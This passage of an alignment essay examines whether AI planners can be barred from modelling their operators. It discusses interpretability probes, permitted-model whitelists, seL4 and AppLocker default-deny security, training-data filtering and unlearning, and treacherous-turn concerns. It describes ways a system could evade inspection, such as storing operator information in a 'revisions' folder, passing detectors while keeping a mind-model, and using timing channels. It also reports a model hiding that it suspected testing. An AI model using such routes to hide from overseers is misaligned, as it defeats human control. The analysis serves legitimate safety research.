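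Unfortunately, almost everything contains some information about people. Suppose an operator is awake during the day and asleep at night, and that each lasts twelve hours. A clock that shows only whether it is day or night then has a full bit of information about whether the operator is awake. Donald Hobson, who took part in the discussion, objected that mutual information sets too low a bar. Hobson proposed measuring it conditional on physics and other background facts:

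I(M; H | B)

Here B stands for the background. If B includes the time of day, the clock's score falls to zero.

The result now depends on what the designers put in B. If they include the record of past key presses, the forecast *x* also scores zero, because the planner calculates *x* from that record and adds no other information. So they have to leave out everything that people have influenced, but this requires them to know already where people have had an influence, which the measure was supposed to show.

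Mutual information has a deeper problem with facts that a system could work out, because it treats whatever follows from the background as already known. Suppose a planner worked out from physics and biology alone how people react to bad news. If those reactions follow from the background facts, the planner's conclusions count as no additional information, however much work they took and however useful they are for manipulation. Yudkowsky's example of a mathematician who must not learn whether 333 is prime raises the same problem, since the answer follows from arithmetic but someone still has to calculate it.

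Garrabrant accepted that mutual information was not the right measure, and had meant only that the right one would share some of the same intuition. Garrabrant thought it might be something like "logical mutual information", which would cover facts that follow from others but take work to derive, and admitted that nobody had yet invented this concept or knew what it meant.

Another difficulty is that mutual information is defined for quantities that vary. This came up in 2021, when Christiano considered hiding facts about people from an AI so that answering questions honestly would be easier for it than predicting what a human would say. An operator's mood varies from hour to hour, so testers can compare the planner's internal state when the operator is trusting with its state when the operator is suspicious. Human nature does not vary in this way, so to measure how much a system knows about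 what people are like, testers would have to repeat its whole training in many worlds where people were different.

Suppose that nearly all operators skim the end of a long report. A planner that puts every fault on the last page exploits this fact about people. If the testers bring in a thousand different operators, almost all of them will skim the end too, so there is almost no variation for the planner's internal state to correlate with. Rotating operators therefore helps to detect models of particular individuals, but not a model of what operators have in common.

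Designers could instead use an adversary like the one in the experiment on tweets, which could learn each author's race or gender only from the network's internal numbers. But if the adversary is tested on facts about people in general, its correct answers may not come from the planner. For example, it may have already learned elsewhere that people skim the end of long reports. The designers could try to prevent this by giving the adversary little time or computing power to learn, but the planner might then hold the information in a form that such a weak adversary can't decode.

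### What interpretability can detect now

A detector for mind-models would have to come largely from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. The field's leading groups have recently become less ambitious about complete explanations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's move from trying to understand every mechanism in a neural network towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change at Google DeepMind. This matters for a ban because an inspector with a complete account of a system could in principle look for mind-models under every description. Partial tools can show that a mind-model is present, but failing to find one with them is much weaker evidence that the system has none.

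Developers also need these tools more than before. They can often learn what a language model is considering by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A planner with this ability could take its operator's mood into account without mentioning it in the text.

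The most promising tools for recognising a model of a person under any name don't require an inspector to decide in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns a piece of the original model's internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. A closer reconstruction implies that the description captured more of the activity. The descriptions mentioned traits that the model had inferred about its user, such as gender or occupation. They also showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

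According to Lindsey, Anthropic already builds monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be its main defence. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, notes that the descriptions can contain false statements and depend on which layer an inspector examines, so a finding needs independent confirmation.

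Even a perfectly accurate translation might not reveal a mind-model. The keyboard planner's *x* could be translated as "the next key will probably be reject", which is true and sounds harmless. The inspector would have to notice that the planner also uses this forecast to choose what to tell the operator.

The same difficulty would remain even if researchers could read every part of a network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers are much closer to this than most of them think. Cammarata claims that they can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and blames earlier failures largely on poor architectures and weak tools. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, inspectors would have accurate labels for the parts, but they would still have to work out whether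 a particular combination lets the system predict or steer a person.

Many other detectors are probes, which look for something the inspector has already named. Their scores are easy to misread. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what a simple reader could predict from part of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could predict from all of it. The share of the available range that a probe recovers is

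U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This helps with the adversary that knows too much, since the floor shows how well it would do without looking inside the system.

Garg applied the test to Chen and colleagues' probes for user attributes. A simple classifier given only the words of the conversation was 92% to 98% accurate, about the same as the probes. The imaginary users had revealed the attributes in what they wrote, so the probes' high scores don't show whether there is an internal user model. Garg's comparison doesn't cover the study's steering results, which are stronger evidence of one.

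Other claims held up in the comparison. Researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and tested them on a different kind of statement. The probes were right at least 96% of the time, while a reader given only the text did no better than chance.

One of Garg's cases shows how a change of description can hide a model. Othello-GPT is a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello, in which players turn over each other's discs. When researchers used a linear probe to classify each square as black, white or empty, it was right 74% of the time. Someone reading the move list could get 80% right just from who placed each disc, without working out which discs had been turned over. But when other researchers used a linear probe to classify each square as "mine", "theirs" or empty, it was right 99% of the time. The network represented the board relative to the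 player about to move. An inspector who tested only for black and white could easily have concluded that it had no model of the board beyond the record of moves.

Probes can also fail when their training examples are too obvious. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, probes trained on messages that stated or strongly implied the user's traits scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar messages, where 1 is perfect. On ordinary conversations, the same probes scored only 0.39 to 0.43 at detecting the model's beliefs about its user, while probes trained on ordinary conversations reached about 0.70. A detector that passes tests on staged examples may therefore miss most of what a system infers about real operators.

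The same study also detected whether Llama-3.1-8B represented a user's intentions as benign or hostile, which is closer to a model of the user's mind than a representation of their age or gender. From this alone, the researchers could predict with 88% accuracy whether the model would refuse a request. A similar belief about an operator's intentions would be useful to a planner, and in this case a fairly simple tool could detect it.

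Detecting a model of what someone else believes is less reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which probes could separate what a character in a story believes from what the reader knows. The representations of the reader's knowledge were fairly stable, but those of other people's beliefs changed with the wording of the prompt, even when the wording should have made no difference. The representations of other people's beliefs became more reliable in larger models, which should make detection easier in the capable systems that a ban is meant for, although those systems would also model minds better.

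Once the designers find a user model, they also want to know what the system does with it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces individual inferences, such as how a model works out a user's likely gender from their interest in lifting weights. The researchers had to make the model output its guess by having it fill in an imaginary Wikipedia infobox. But a planner can adjust a progress report to suit its operator without ever outputting its guess. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, lists questions that overseers would ideally be able to ask, including whether a model treats users differently after inferring something about their identity. Steinhardt proposes training a separate AI system on large numbers of experiments to answer such questions.

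All these results come from systems that nobody had trained to pass the detector. If designers train a system until a detector finds nothing, the system may learn to pass the detector while keeping its mind-model.

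## Is a list of permitted models more stable than a list of forbidden ones?

Any practical test for mind-models will sometimes miss one, and under a blacklist the system can go on using it. A whitelist keeps out unfamiliar models even if nobody understands what they do.

Since the 1960s, computer security engineers have argued for listing what is permitted rather than what is forbidden, because mistakes in a list of permissions are easier to find. Users soon complain if a legitimate program is missing from the list and won't run, whereas a harmful program missing from a list of prohibitions may run without anyone noticing.

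Yudkowsky takes the same view of AI. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* explains that Yudkowsky's story *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus* includes a world with plans for a limited AI that it would build only in an emergency. One design principle in those plans is that wherever the system draws a boundary, it should rule things in rather than out.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the advantage with an AI that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other objects. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, it has no reason to avoid poison unless one of the other objects was a poisoned burrito. If the designers add an example with botulinum toxin, they may still get a burrito with ricin, and after they add ricin they may get radioactive iodine. If the AI instead learns a simple rule that covers the five burritos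 and as little else as possible, it stays close to examples that happened to be safe, and the designers don't have to think of every poison.

Designers could define the permitted operator models from examples such as "approval arrives nine days in ten" and "approval is rarer on Fridays". A narrow rule covering both would permit averages by date and exclude models with hidden variables. However, Arbital warns that even a simple, narrow concept may include dangerous instances, and strong optimisation may find them. One suggested precaution is to treat an instance as exceptional if it is the only permitted one with the property being sought. Here, that would mean flagging a permitted model that predicts the operator far better than all the others.

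### Where each design applies its whitelist

Yudkowsky's two designs for a behaviourist genie both use whitelists, but at different points. The self-modifying design uses only a permitted class of models for problems about minds, and these models must be too simple to be conscious. Arbital describes a possible exception for the programmers, whom the system could model in more detail, enough to understand some of their intentions but not enough to manipulate them. This would make the system easier to instruct, but the people it modelled in most detail would be the ones the ban is supposed to protect.

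The system forbids unlisted models by default only when its detector recognises that a problem involves people. Any problem the detector misses goes to the system's ordinary, unrestricted models. Even if the detector catches 99 in 100 problems about people, the system can still produce an unrestricted model of a person when working on the one it misses.

For the restriction to last, a system that can modify itself must also choose to keep it. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* is an essay about a ban on modelling distant superintelligences. It describes a hypothetical AI that notices a block in its own thinking. The AI can't rule out that a hostile superintelligence put it there, so it removes the block. The essay presents this as only one scenario.

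In the fixed design, which doesn't improve itself, each part runs a known algorithm with a known model class, so in principle no part can model a person unless somebody allowed it to. Human monitors could also approve every new subject before the system starts to model it. Yudkowsky thinks that never approving "ways to manipulate the programmers" might be most of what is needed, as long as nothing gets round the list, even by accident.

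This design forbids by default everywhere, but the monitors may not be able to keep up if, as Yudkowsky feared, the system requests a new area of human modelling every second. If each check takes ten minutes, 600 reviewers must be working at any moment. If they wrongly approve one request in a thousand, they let through about 86 a day that they should have refused. They could approve similar requests in groups, but they would need a reliable rule for deciding which requests are similar, and a mind-model with an innocent description could end up in the wrong group.

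Knowing a system's algorithm also doesn't guarantee that its model class is narrow. Engineers know exactly which calculations a language model performs and how training adjusts them, but the network can still represent an enormous range of models, including the models of users that researchers have found inside chatbots.

A ban on self-modification also doesn't stop a system from extending itself with outside tools. People can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic faster, but they built calculators. A freight-planning system with no model of its operator could build a spreadsheet of past approvals and consult it before submitting each plan. The monitors would have to check what the system builds as well as what it contains.

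### What the permitted models can express

A whitelist of models excludes only what those models can't express. If the permitted class can express any computation, it includes every mind-model that a computer could run. Permitting "any short program" reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a short program can still track a few facts about someone's mood. To be safe, a whitelist therefore has to limit what its models can express.

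That limit may have to be very strict, because a planner could recover the whole forbidden model from a permitted class that contains almost the simplest models with any memory. Suppose the designers let the planner model equipment with a standard fault model, in which a machine is either working or faulty, occasionally switches between the two, and makes errors at a different rate in each state. When the planner applies this to the approval terminal, it gets the same probabilities as for the two-state operator described earlier, with "trusting" changed to "working" and "suspicious" to "faulty".

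To keep a permitted model from learning to model the operator, the designers can limit its inputs as well as its form. A fault model that sees only temperatures and voltages can't learn much about the operator's mood unless the operator affects those readings. Alternatively, they can forbid any model with memory from predicting key presses. A model with *n* bits of memory can distinguish at most 2ⁿ kinds of history, and one with no memory has to treat a fifth rejection in a row the same way as the first.

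### What a cruder model costs

The simplest permitted model of the two-state operator assumes that they approve 55% of plans, whatever has happened before. This is correct on average, but it can't track their mood. Suppose the operator has just rejected two plans in a row. The planner can submit another plan, worth 1 if the operator approves it and nothing otherwise, or carry out a fallback that needs no approval and is worth 0.4. Its model gives the new plan an expected value of 0.55, so it submits the plan. But after two rejections the true probability of approval is only 0.286, so the planner's expected loss is

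0.4 − 0.286 = 0.114

The planner has made the right choice according to its own forecast. The loss becomes optimisation pressure when something compares actual results, such as a training process that rewards higher scores, engineers who keep the better of two versions, or a planner that can redesign its own models. Any of these will favour a system that keeps a record of the rejections somewhere.

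The planner needs little memory. Suppose it faces the same choice repeatedly, and the operator keeps pressing keys in the same pattern whichever option the planner takes. The table shows how many points the planner would score on average over 1,000 decisions if it made the best use of what it remembered.

| What the planner remembers | Average points per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it always assumes 0.55 | 550 |
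| The last key press | 581 |
| The last two key presses | 584 |
| The whole record | 589 |

Remembering the last key takes one bit and recovers about four fifths of the loss. The planner could store that bit almost anywhere. For example, it might move each rejected plan to a folder named "revisions". A permitted model of the filing system might then learn that when a plan has just entered this folder, the next submission fails two times in three. The official operator model would still contain only the number 0.55, and an inspector who examined only that model would find it compliant.

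A fixed approval rate removes the planner's reason to steer the operator, which is an important advantage. If the forecast is 0.55 whatever the planner sends, then by the planner's calculation a reassuring message only lowers its score by 0.1. Designers could keep this advantage and reduce the loss by letting the forecast depend on past key presses but not on the planner's messages. After two rejections, the planner would then choose the fallback and avoid losing 0.114.

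Some pressure would remain, because sending the message first would raise the probability of approval to 0.593. After the deduction, the planner would expect 0.493, which is 0.093 more than the fallback is worth. If we look one decision ahead, the change reduces the planner's loss after two rejections from 0.207 to 0.093. The remaining 0.093 is the gain from learning how its messages affect the operator, which is the knowledge the designers most want to withhold.

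Developers may not accept even a modest loss of effectiveness. Christiano, who also doubted that the behaviourist genie would be safe, thought it would be shocking if people gave up so much effectiveness for safety. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano suggested that this would require very good coordination and the failure of every other reasonable approach to controlling AI. In the example, the planner with the fixed rate scores about 7% below the best possible score. A system that designs alloys might lose much less, while one that negotiates contracts would probably be useless with such a crude model of people.

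### Keeping operator models out of engineering

The smuggled folder works because one part of the planner can use information that another part collected. Yudkowsky's story includes a principle meant to limit this, called "domaining". The AI should work out only what its task requires, and ideally it should keep most of its searches within one subject, because many of the threats come from reasoning across subjects. In his example, an AI working out how to build a molecular manipulator head shouldn't reason about its operators at the same time, even with permitted models.

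The freight planner could be split into two components. The first would use data on roads, lorries and orders to produce twenty schedules, with no information about who reviews them or what happened to earlier ones. The second would have the permitted operator model and would decide only when to submit the cheapest schedule. The first component then couldn't tailor a schedule to the operator's tastes, and the second couldn't change the schedule.

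If the second component also chose among the twenty schedules, some steering could return. A choice among twenty options carries at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information. The component could pick the most persuasive of the twenty, which might happen to omit an awkward cost, but it couldn't search millions of wordings for the one most likely to win approval. Designers can therefore limit how strongly one subject influences another even if they can't separate the two completely.

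Domaining is easiest for a task like the manipulator head, where people play no part in the physics. Delivery times depend on drivers and dispatchers, so the scheduling component needs some information about them. Training can also undo the separation. If designers reward both components whenever the operator approves a plan, the scheduling component can learn to produce schedules that please the operator without receiving a record of key presses. To avoid this, the designers would have to train it on something like actual cost and delivery time, and accept that some of its schedules will annoy their reviewers.

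### What default-deny has achieved in computer security

Security engineers have built systems that enforce this kind of separation. In 2013, attackers working for DARPA, the US defence research agency, took over the computers of an unmanned Boeing helicopter, the Little Bird. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the attackers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Engineers then rebuilt its software on seL4, a microkernel, or small core program that controls how other programs run and exchange data. Its developers have machine-checked proofs that no component can gain more access than the system's policy gives it. In a suitably configured system, information also flows only where the policy explicitly allows.

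DARPA's *HACMS*, an account of the programme, reports that the attackers then had six weeks to break in and failed. DARPA next gave them control of the camera system, but they couldn't get from there into anything else. They failed again when DARPA repeated the test in flight with pilots on board.

This is a success for default-deny rules against skilled attackers who had every reason to get round them. It worked because the engineers could specify which connections the helicopter needed and prove that no others existed. Designers could use the same technique to keep the freight planner's scheduling component from receiving key presses. But the proof only covers which components can send data to which others, not what a component can infer from data it legitimately receives. A component that has to forecast approvals must receive the key presses, and isolating it doesn't stop it from building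 a mind-model from them.

The proof also does not cover timing channels, through which one component gets information from how long another takes. In the freight system, the scheduling component might detect that its next job arrives late whenever the operator hesitates. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) identifies another limit in a high-assurance autopilot from the same programme. The autopilot checked that incoming commands were authentic and followed the protocol, but this protected it only against malformed messages. Similarly, a progress report can follow every formatting rule and still mislead the operator.

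Default-deny has a more mixed record on office computers, where administrators use application whitelists to control which programs can run. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, say that these lists can stop unknown malware much better than ordinary antivirus software, which blocks only what it detects as bad. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Top four mitigation strategies to protect your ICT system* (2012) estimates that whitelisting and three other measures would together have mitigated at least 85% of the intrusions the agency responded to in 2011. But those intrusions used unsophisticated techniques, and the agency claims protection only against attackers of low to moderate sophistication.

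More capable attackers often don't need to run a forbidden program, because they can misuse permitted ones. Windows comes with many Microsoft programs that most whitelists approve by default, and some of these can launch other code. Microsoft's *Security considerations for AppLocker* explains that AppLocker, a whitelisting tool, controls whether a program can start but not what it does afterwards. AppLocker also can't control some kinds of interpreted code, such as Office macros. A whitelist that includes a program able to run arbitrary instructions has the same weakness as a permitted model class that can express any computation.

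The remedy has been to add a blacklist. The Australian Signals Directorate advises administrators to block the approved Microsoft programs that attackers are known to misuse, using a list that Microsoft maintains. That list can also have gaps. *Copy-Paste Pitfalls* (2025), by the security company Varonis, reports that a wrong version number in Microsoft's suggested AppLocker blacklist left a way round it.

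Administrators also have to decide how to identify an approved program. Sedgewick and colleagues advise against relying on the filename alone, since an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a harmless one. It is more reliable to approve a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Designers could likewise approve an operator model's exact parameters and reject any altered version. This would stop the approved model from gradually becoming a mind-model as it learns, but every legitimate update would need a new approval.

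Sedgewick and colleagues describe a similar burden for administrators, who need dedicated staff to maintain the list and some way to handle programs they haven't yet judged safe or harmful. They find whitelisting more practical on centrally managed computers that always do the same work, such as a public kiosk that runs only a web browser and its security software. A freight planner that handles the same routes every week might suit a whitelist for the same reason. A planner that takes on new kinds of work would keep needing new models, and its reviewers would have to judge each one or leave the planner without it.

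## Can a system be kept ignorant of people and still be useful?

Lists of permitted models and lists of forbidden models are both meant to restrain a system that has plenty of evidence about people and would gain by using it. Designers could withhold the evidence instead. A planner that has never read an email or seen a record of anyone's decisions would still gain from predicting people, but it has no evidence from which to build a model of their minds, so nobody has to recognise or review such a model.

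To keep a system ignorant of people, developers have to stop it from learning about them during both training and use. Most current systems are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and a system in use must take instructions from somebody.

### Training without people

Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by humans. A program creates these environments from rules and random numbers, as some video games create landscapes. A system could practise building bridges in millions of these worlds, and a program could score each bridge by calculating the load at which it fails. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that some existing safety methods might also work without human models if an algorithm replaced the person giving feedback.

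In 2020 Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, described a similar idea called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Designers would train the system only on abstract problems in these subjects, and use transparency tools to check that it modelled nothing else. Hubinger pointed out that such a system could still create other models that represent things outside these problems. For example, it might answer a scheduling problem with a program that learns from data, and that program could start learning about dispatchers once somebody ran it. Hubinger suggested that designers would have to stop the system from developing any optimiser inside itself, or ensure that any such optimiser pursued only its immediate task.

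Some useful narrow systems have already been built with almost no information about people. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules of the board game Go, and it became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from protein sequences and from structures that laboratories had measured. Neither learned from human text. AlphaFold's data does reflect people slightly, because biologists chose which proteins to study, but it's hard to see how anyone could use that information to manipulate an operator.

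Garrabrant hoped to extend this approach to problems that a computer could solve by brute force if it had unlimited time, such as solving equations or searching for an efficient algorithm. A program can set and score these problems without human help. Scientists would then have to turn questions about, say, quantum computers or brain scanning into problems of this form, and Garrabrant admitted not knowing how to do this.

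### Facts that nobody stated

In 2021, Christiano considered hiding facts about people from an AI to encourage honest answers. He agreed that this would remove one incentive to predict humans if the AI had no information about them at all. But a system that works in the human world sees things people have made. A warehouse database with a column for "fragile" and none for "magnetic", for example, shows what its users worry about. Christiano thought moderate leakage of this kind might be harmless, but was uncomfortable relying on that.

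Training a system to answer questions also teaches it how people think. Suppose engineers train the freight planner to say whether a lorry is late, and correct its mistakes. It learns that they call a lorry late after ten minutes, but don't mind if it arrives on time and half empty. To answer well, the planner has to translate between its own model of the world and theirs, and the corrections teach it theirs. Christiano argued that hiding other facts about humans doesn't help here, because the training itself supplies the information.

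Language models can also piece together a fact that no single document contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between an unnamed place, such as "City 50337", and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. City 50337 was Paris, but this was not in any of the statements. A distance to Sydney puts the place on a circle around Sydney. A distance to another city gives a second circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which point is right.

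The researchers trained ten copies of the model on about 5,000 statements of distances for each of five places, with some error added to the distances. They then asked which cities the places were, without showing the models any of the statements or letting them reason in writing. The models named the right city 56% of the time. They could also use what they had worked out to pick a typical food from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, giving the right one a probability of 57% on average.

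In another experiment, the models were trained on the results of individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The probabilities that the trained models gave were enough to identify which of these coins a model had been trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4. A planner that sees only individual approvals could likewise learn whether its operator approves 70% or 80% of plans, even if the designers delete every document that mentions the rate.

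Treutlein and colleagues found this ability unreliable, especially for complicated facts, and thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they compared, and current models are far more capable than either. A model can also give some of the hints more weight than others. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier work in which language models absorbed more from sources consistent with later training data than from sources that contradicted it.

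But GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris, including where it is and what people eat there. The researchers hid only the link between Paris and City 50337. A system trained in generated worlds would have no concept of a worried manager to connect the hints to, and would have to invent one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against deleting selected facts from a language model's training data than against training a system without human data from the start.

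Christiano objected more broadly that a safety method shouldn't depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. Security engineers call a similar mistake "security through obscurity", which means relying on a lock that is safe only while nobody knows how it works. They prefer to publish the design and keep a random key secret, because knowing the design doesn't reveal the key, and the key can be changed. Human nature can't be changed like a key, and the planner finds clues to it in nearly everything people make.

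### Removing a subject from the training data

Developers who want a general-purpose system could train it on human text with the dangerous parts removed. The best evidence that this works comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and tried to keep them from learning facts related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version used a classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed.

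The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the deleted subject when they had to judge each possible answer on its own. Their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer. The researchers then tried to teach the subject back to them with about 300 million tokens of relevant text (a token is a word or part of one). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

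Filtering can also be more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by blanking out individual tokens and keeping the rest of each document. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they deleted whole documents instead, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the computation. On two tests of medical knowledge, the filtered models scored close to chance, and they did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

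The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging, but the largest of these models was tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn the subject from the few passages about it that remain in the training data. They cite GPT-2, a 2019 language model that picked up basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents.

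Deleting knowledge from a finished model, known as unlearning, would be cheaper than training a new one but is much less reliable. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that existing methods mostly obscure knowledge instead of removing it, and that a little further training can quickly bring it back. Rathi and Radford compared their filter with a leading unlearning method. At the largest model size, an attacker needed only a thirteenth as much medical text to restore the unlearned model's ability as to restore the filtered model's. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing methods also fail when the model is compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a common way to run models more cheaply. The study proposes a method that survives compression better but does not present it as a complete solution.

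Unlearning can also damage knowledge the developers wanted to keep. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that standard tests check subjects far from the deleted one, so a model can lose harmless expert knowledge close to it while its general scores stay high. The survey describes another side effect, in which words from the deleted subject become triggers that spoil the model's answers to innocent questions. If designers made a freight planner unlearn how dispatchers make decisions, it might then fail at any question containing the word "dispatcher".

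### People are not a narrow subject

Facts about a particular virus appear in relatively few documents, and a model can do without them when it writes code or plans a route. O'Brien and colleagues think this is why their filter worked. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity.

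Knowledge of people seems closer to the second kind. To remove one specialised part of biology, O'Brien and colleagues had to delete about one document in twelve. A similar list of filter terms for human psychology would include "thinks", "wants", "worried" and "promised", and filtering with it would remove most novels, news reports and letters. The remaining text would still describe what people buy, build and complain about.

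Filtering mistakes also matter more when there is more material to remove. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of text, of which 0.1% concern a narrow subject and 30% concern human affairs. A filter that misses one relevant token in a hundred leaves 100 million tokens about the narrow subject and 30 billion about people. Those 30 billion tokens are a hundred times the amount of text that O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to reverse the filtering.

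Language models learn to reason about other minds without special training. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed two families of models through training and tested them on stories in which a character has a false belief. Only models that were large enough and had read enough text did better than chance, and the ability appeared relatively late in training. It was also fragile, since the word "thinks" made models more likely to attribute a false belief to a character whose belief was true. Developers might therefore prevent this ability from developing by using a small model or stopping training early, but they would lose many other abilities too.

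Larger models go much further. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nested statements such as "I think that you believe that she knows". GPT-4, now an old model, matched adults overall and beat them on statements with six levels.

If this ability occupied its own part of a network, designers could perhaps remove that part and keep the rest. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched several language models for the parameters most important to reasoning about minds, excluding those most important to language in general. They then overwrote the parameters they had found, sometimes as few as one in 100,000. The models became much worse at false-belief stories, but their ability to predict ordinary text barely changed.

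The same change also made the models worse at copying out a text accurately, and most of them did worse on a test of general knowledge, so it isn't the clean separation a designer would want. The parameters affect how the models keep track of word order. In models that handle word order differently, the researchers found no small set of parameters that had the same effect when changed. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) found signs of a similar overlap in 13 models. It suggests that reasoning about minds and understanding what speakers mean may both rely on the mechanisms that track what happens to objects in a story, and a freight planner needs those mechanisms to follow its parcels.

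A model might still be persuasive even if designers could remove its understanding of minds. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set up a game in which a player chooses what information to reveal to persuade someone to support one of three policies. They conclude that persuasion can work without explicit reasoning about what the other person knows or wants, for instance through rhetoric, and that OpenAI's o3 is very good at this. Because o3 was trained on a vast amount of human argument, its success shows that a filter aimed at psychology would also have to remove speeches and advertisements. It doesn't show that a system trained only on physics could do the same.

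O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite papers on the dangerous subject to include errors, then trained models on the altered papers. This often increased the models' scores on the subject, perhaps because they still learned its concepts and vocabulary. Designers who gave a planner invented psychology would run a similar risk, since even bad psychology includes the idea that people have beliefs and act on them.

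Keeping a system ignorant of a narrower subject looks more practical. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out material about how developers test and monitor AI systems, including the traps they set to see whether a model misbehaves. Like the biology, this is precise knowledge found in relatively few documents. A system without it could still model its operator, so it wouldn't satisfy a ban on mind-models, but it would have less information about how to avoid detection.

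### How long the ignorance would last

A filter controls what a system learns in training but not what it reads afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, all about the subject removed from the training data. Their filtered models did well when given the abstract containing each answer. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the subject, stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both supplied the abstracts and retrained the models on the subject. A freight-planning system with access to its company's email can read thousands of similar passages about the people it works with.

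It could learn a lot from the keyboard alone. The two-state operator described earlier approves about 73% of plans after an approval and 33% after a rejection. A planner that has never encountered a person can find this pattern by counting. If it has seen *n* decisions of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about

√((0.73 × 0.27 + 0.33 × 0.67) / n) = √(0.42 / n)

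The difference of 0.40 is three times the standard error when *n* is about 24. Since 45% of decisions are rejections, the planner would reach that number after seeing fewer than 60 decisions. It could then time its submissions to suit the operator's mood.

A system would need longer to discover more complicated facts about people, and overseers might notice it doing so. Rathi and Radford argue that an advanced model without knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at length, which would give monitors more to detect. This helps only if the model writes its reasoning down. Treutlein and colleagues' models identified Paris without writing out any reasoning, and recent frontier models can solve increasingly hard problems without doing so.

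Shah agreed with Garrabrant that ignorance of people would make a system safer if it were only somewhat more capable than humans. They were concerned about a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it can defeat its overseers and then acts against them. To succeed, it needs to know how they will react. But Shah thought the protection would fail for an arbitrarily intelligent system. A system with goals would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It would find people there and might learn to outwit them very quickly. Garrabrant didn't dispute this and never meant the restriction to be permanent, since people would eventually want AI to take account of their values.

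### What an ignorant system could do

Shah objects that a system can't do anything people like without some information about what they want, so in that sense there is always some incentive to model them. Kumar and Garrabrant raised the same difficulty themselves. If the system can't learn what people want, people have to write it down, and they usually leave something out. A freight company might ask for the lowest cost with every parcel on time, and get a plan that sends lorries past a hospital all night. A planner that knew what its operators cared about could have guessed that they would object.

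Ignorance of people matters less when the problem is well defined, such as proving a theorem. But Kumar and Garrabrant asked how anyone would bring about a better future using a system that was brilliant at proving theorems or building things atom by atom. Hubinger was fairly optimistic about the economic value of such systems, since advances in medicine or nanotechnology alone could be worth more than anything other forms of AI produced. Arbital also suggests that an AI with an excellent understanding of matter and technology, but not of minds, could do some of the things that would determine how the arrival of advanced AI turns out.

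Helping to make later AI systems safe would be much harder for STEM AI, because that work involves understanding what people want and how an AI might deceive them, subjects its designers have withheld. Hubinger worried that STEM AI could leave the world more vulnerable, because its discoveries would make powerful AI easier to build but no easier to control. One possible remedy was to use STEM AI to develop technologies that might help indirectly, such as emulating human brains on computers, though Hubinger wasn't sure this would work.

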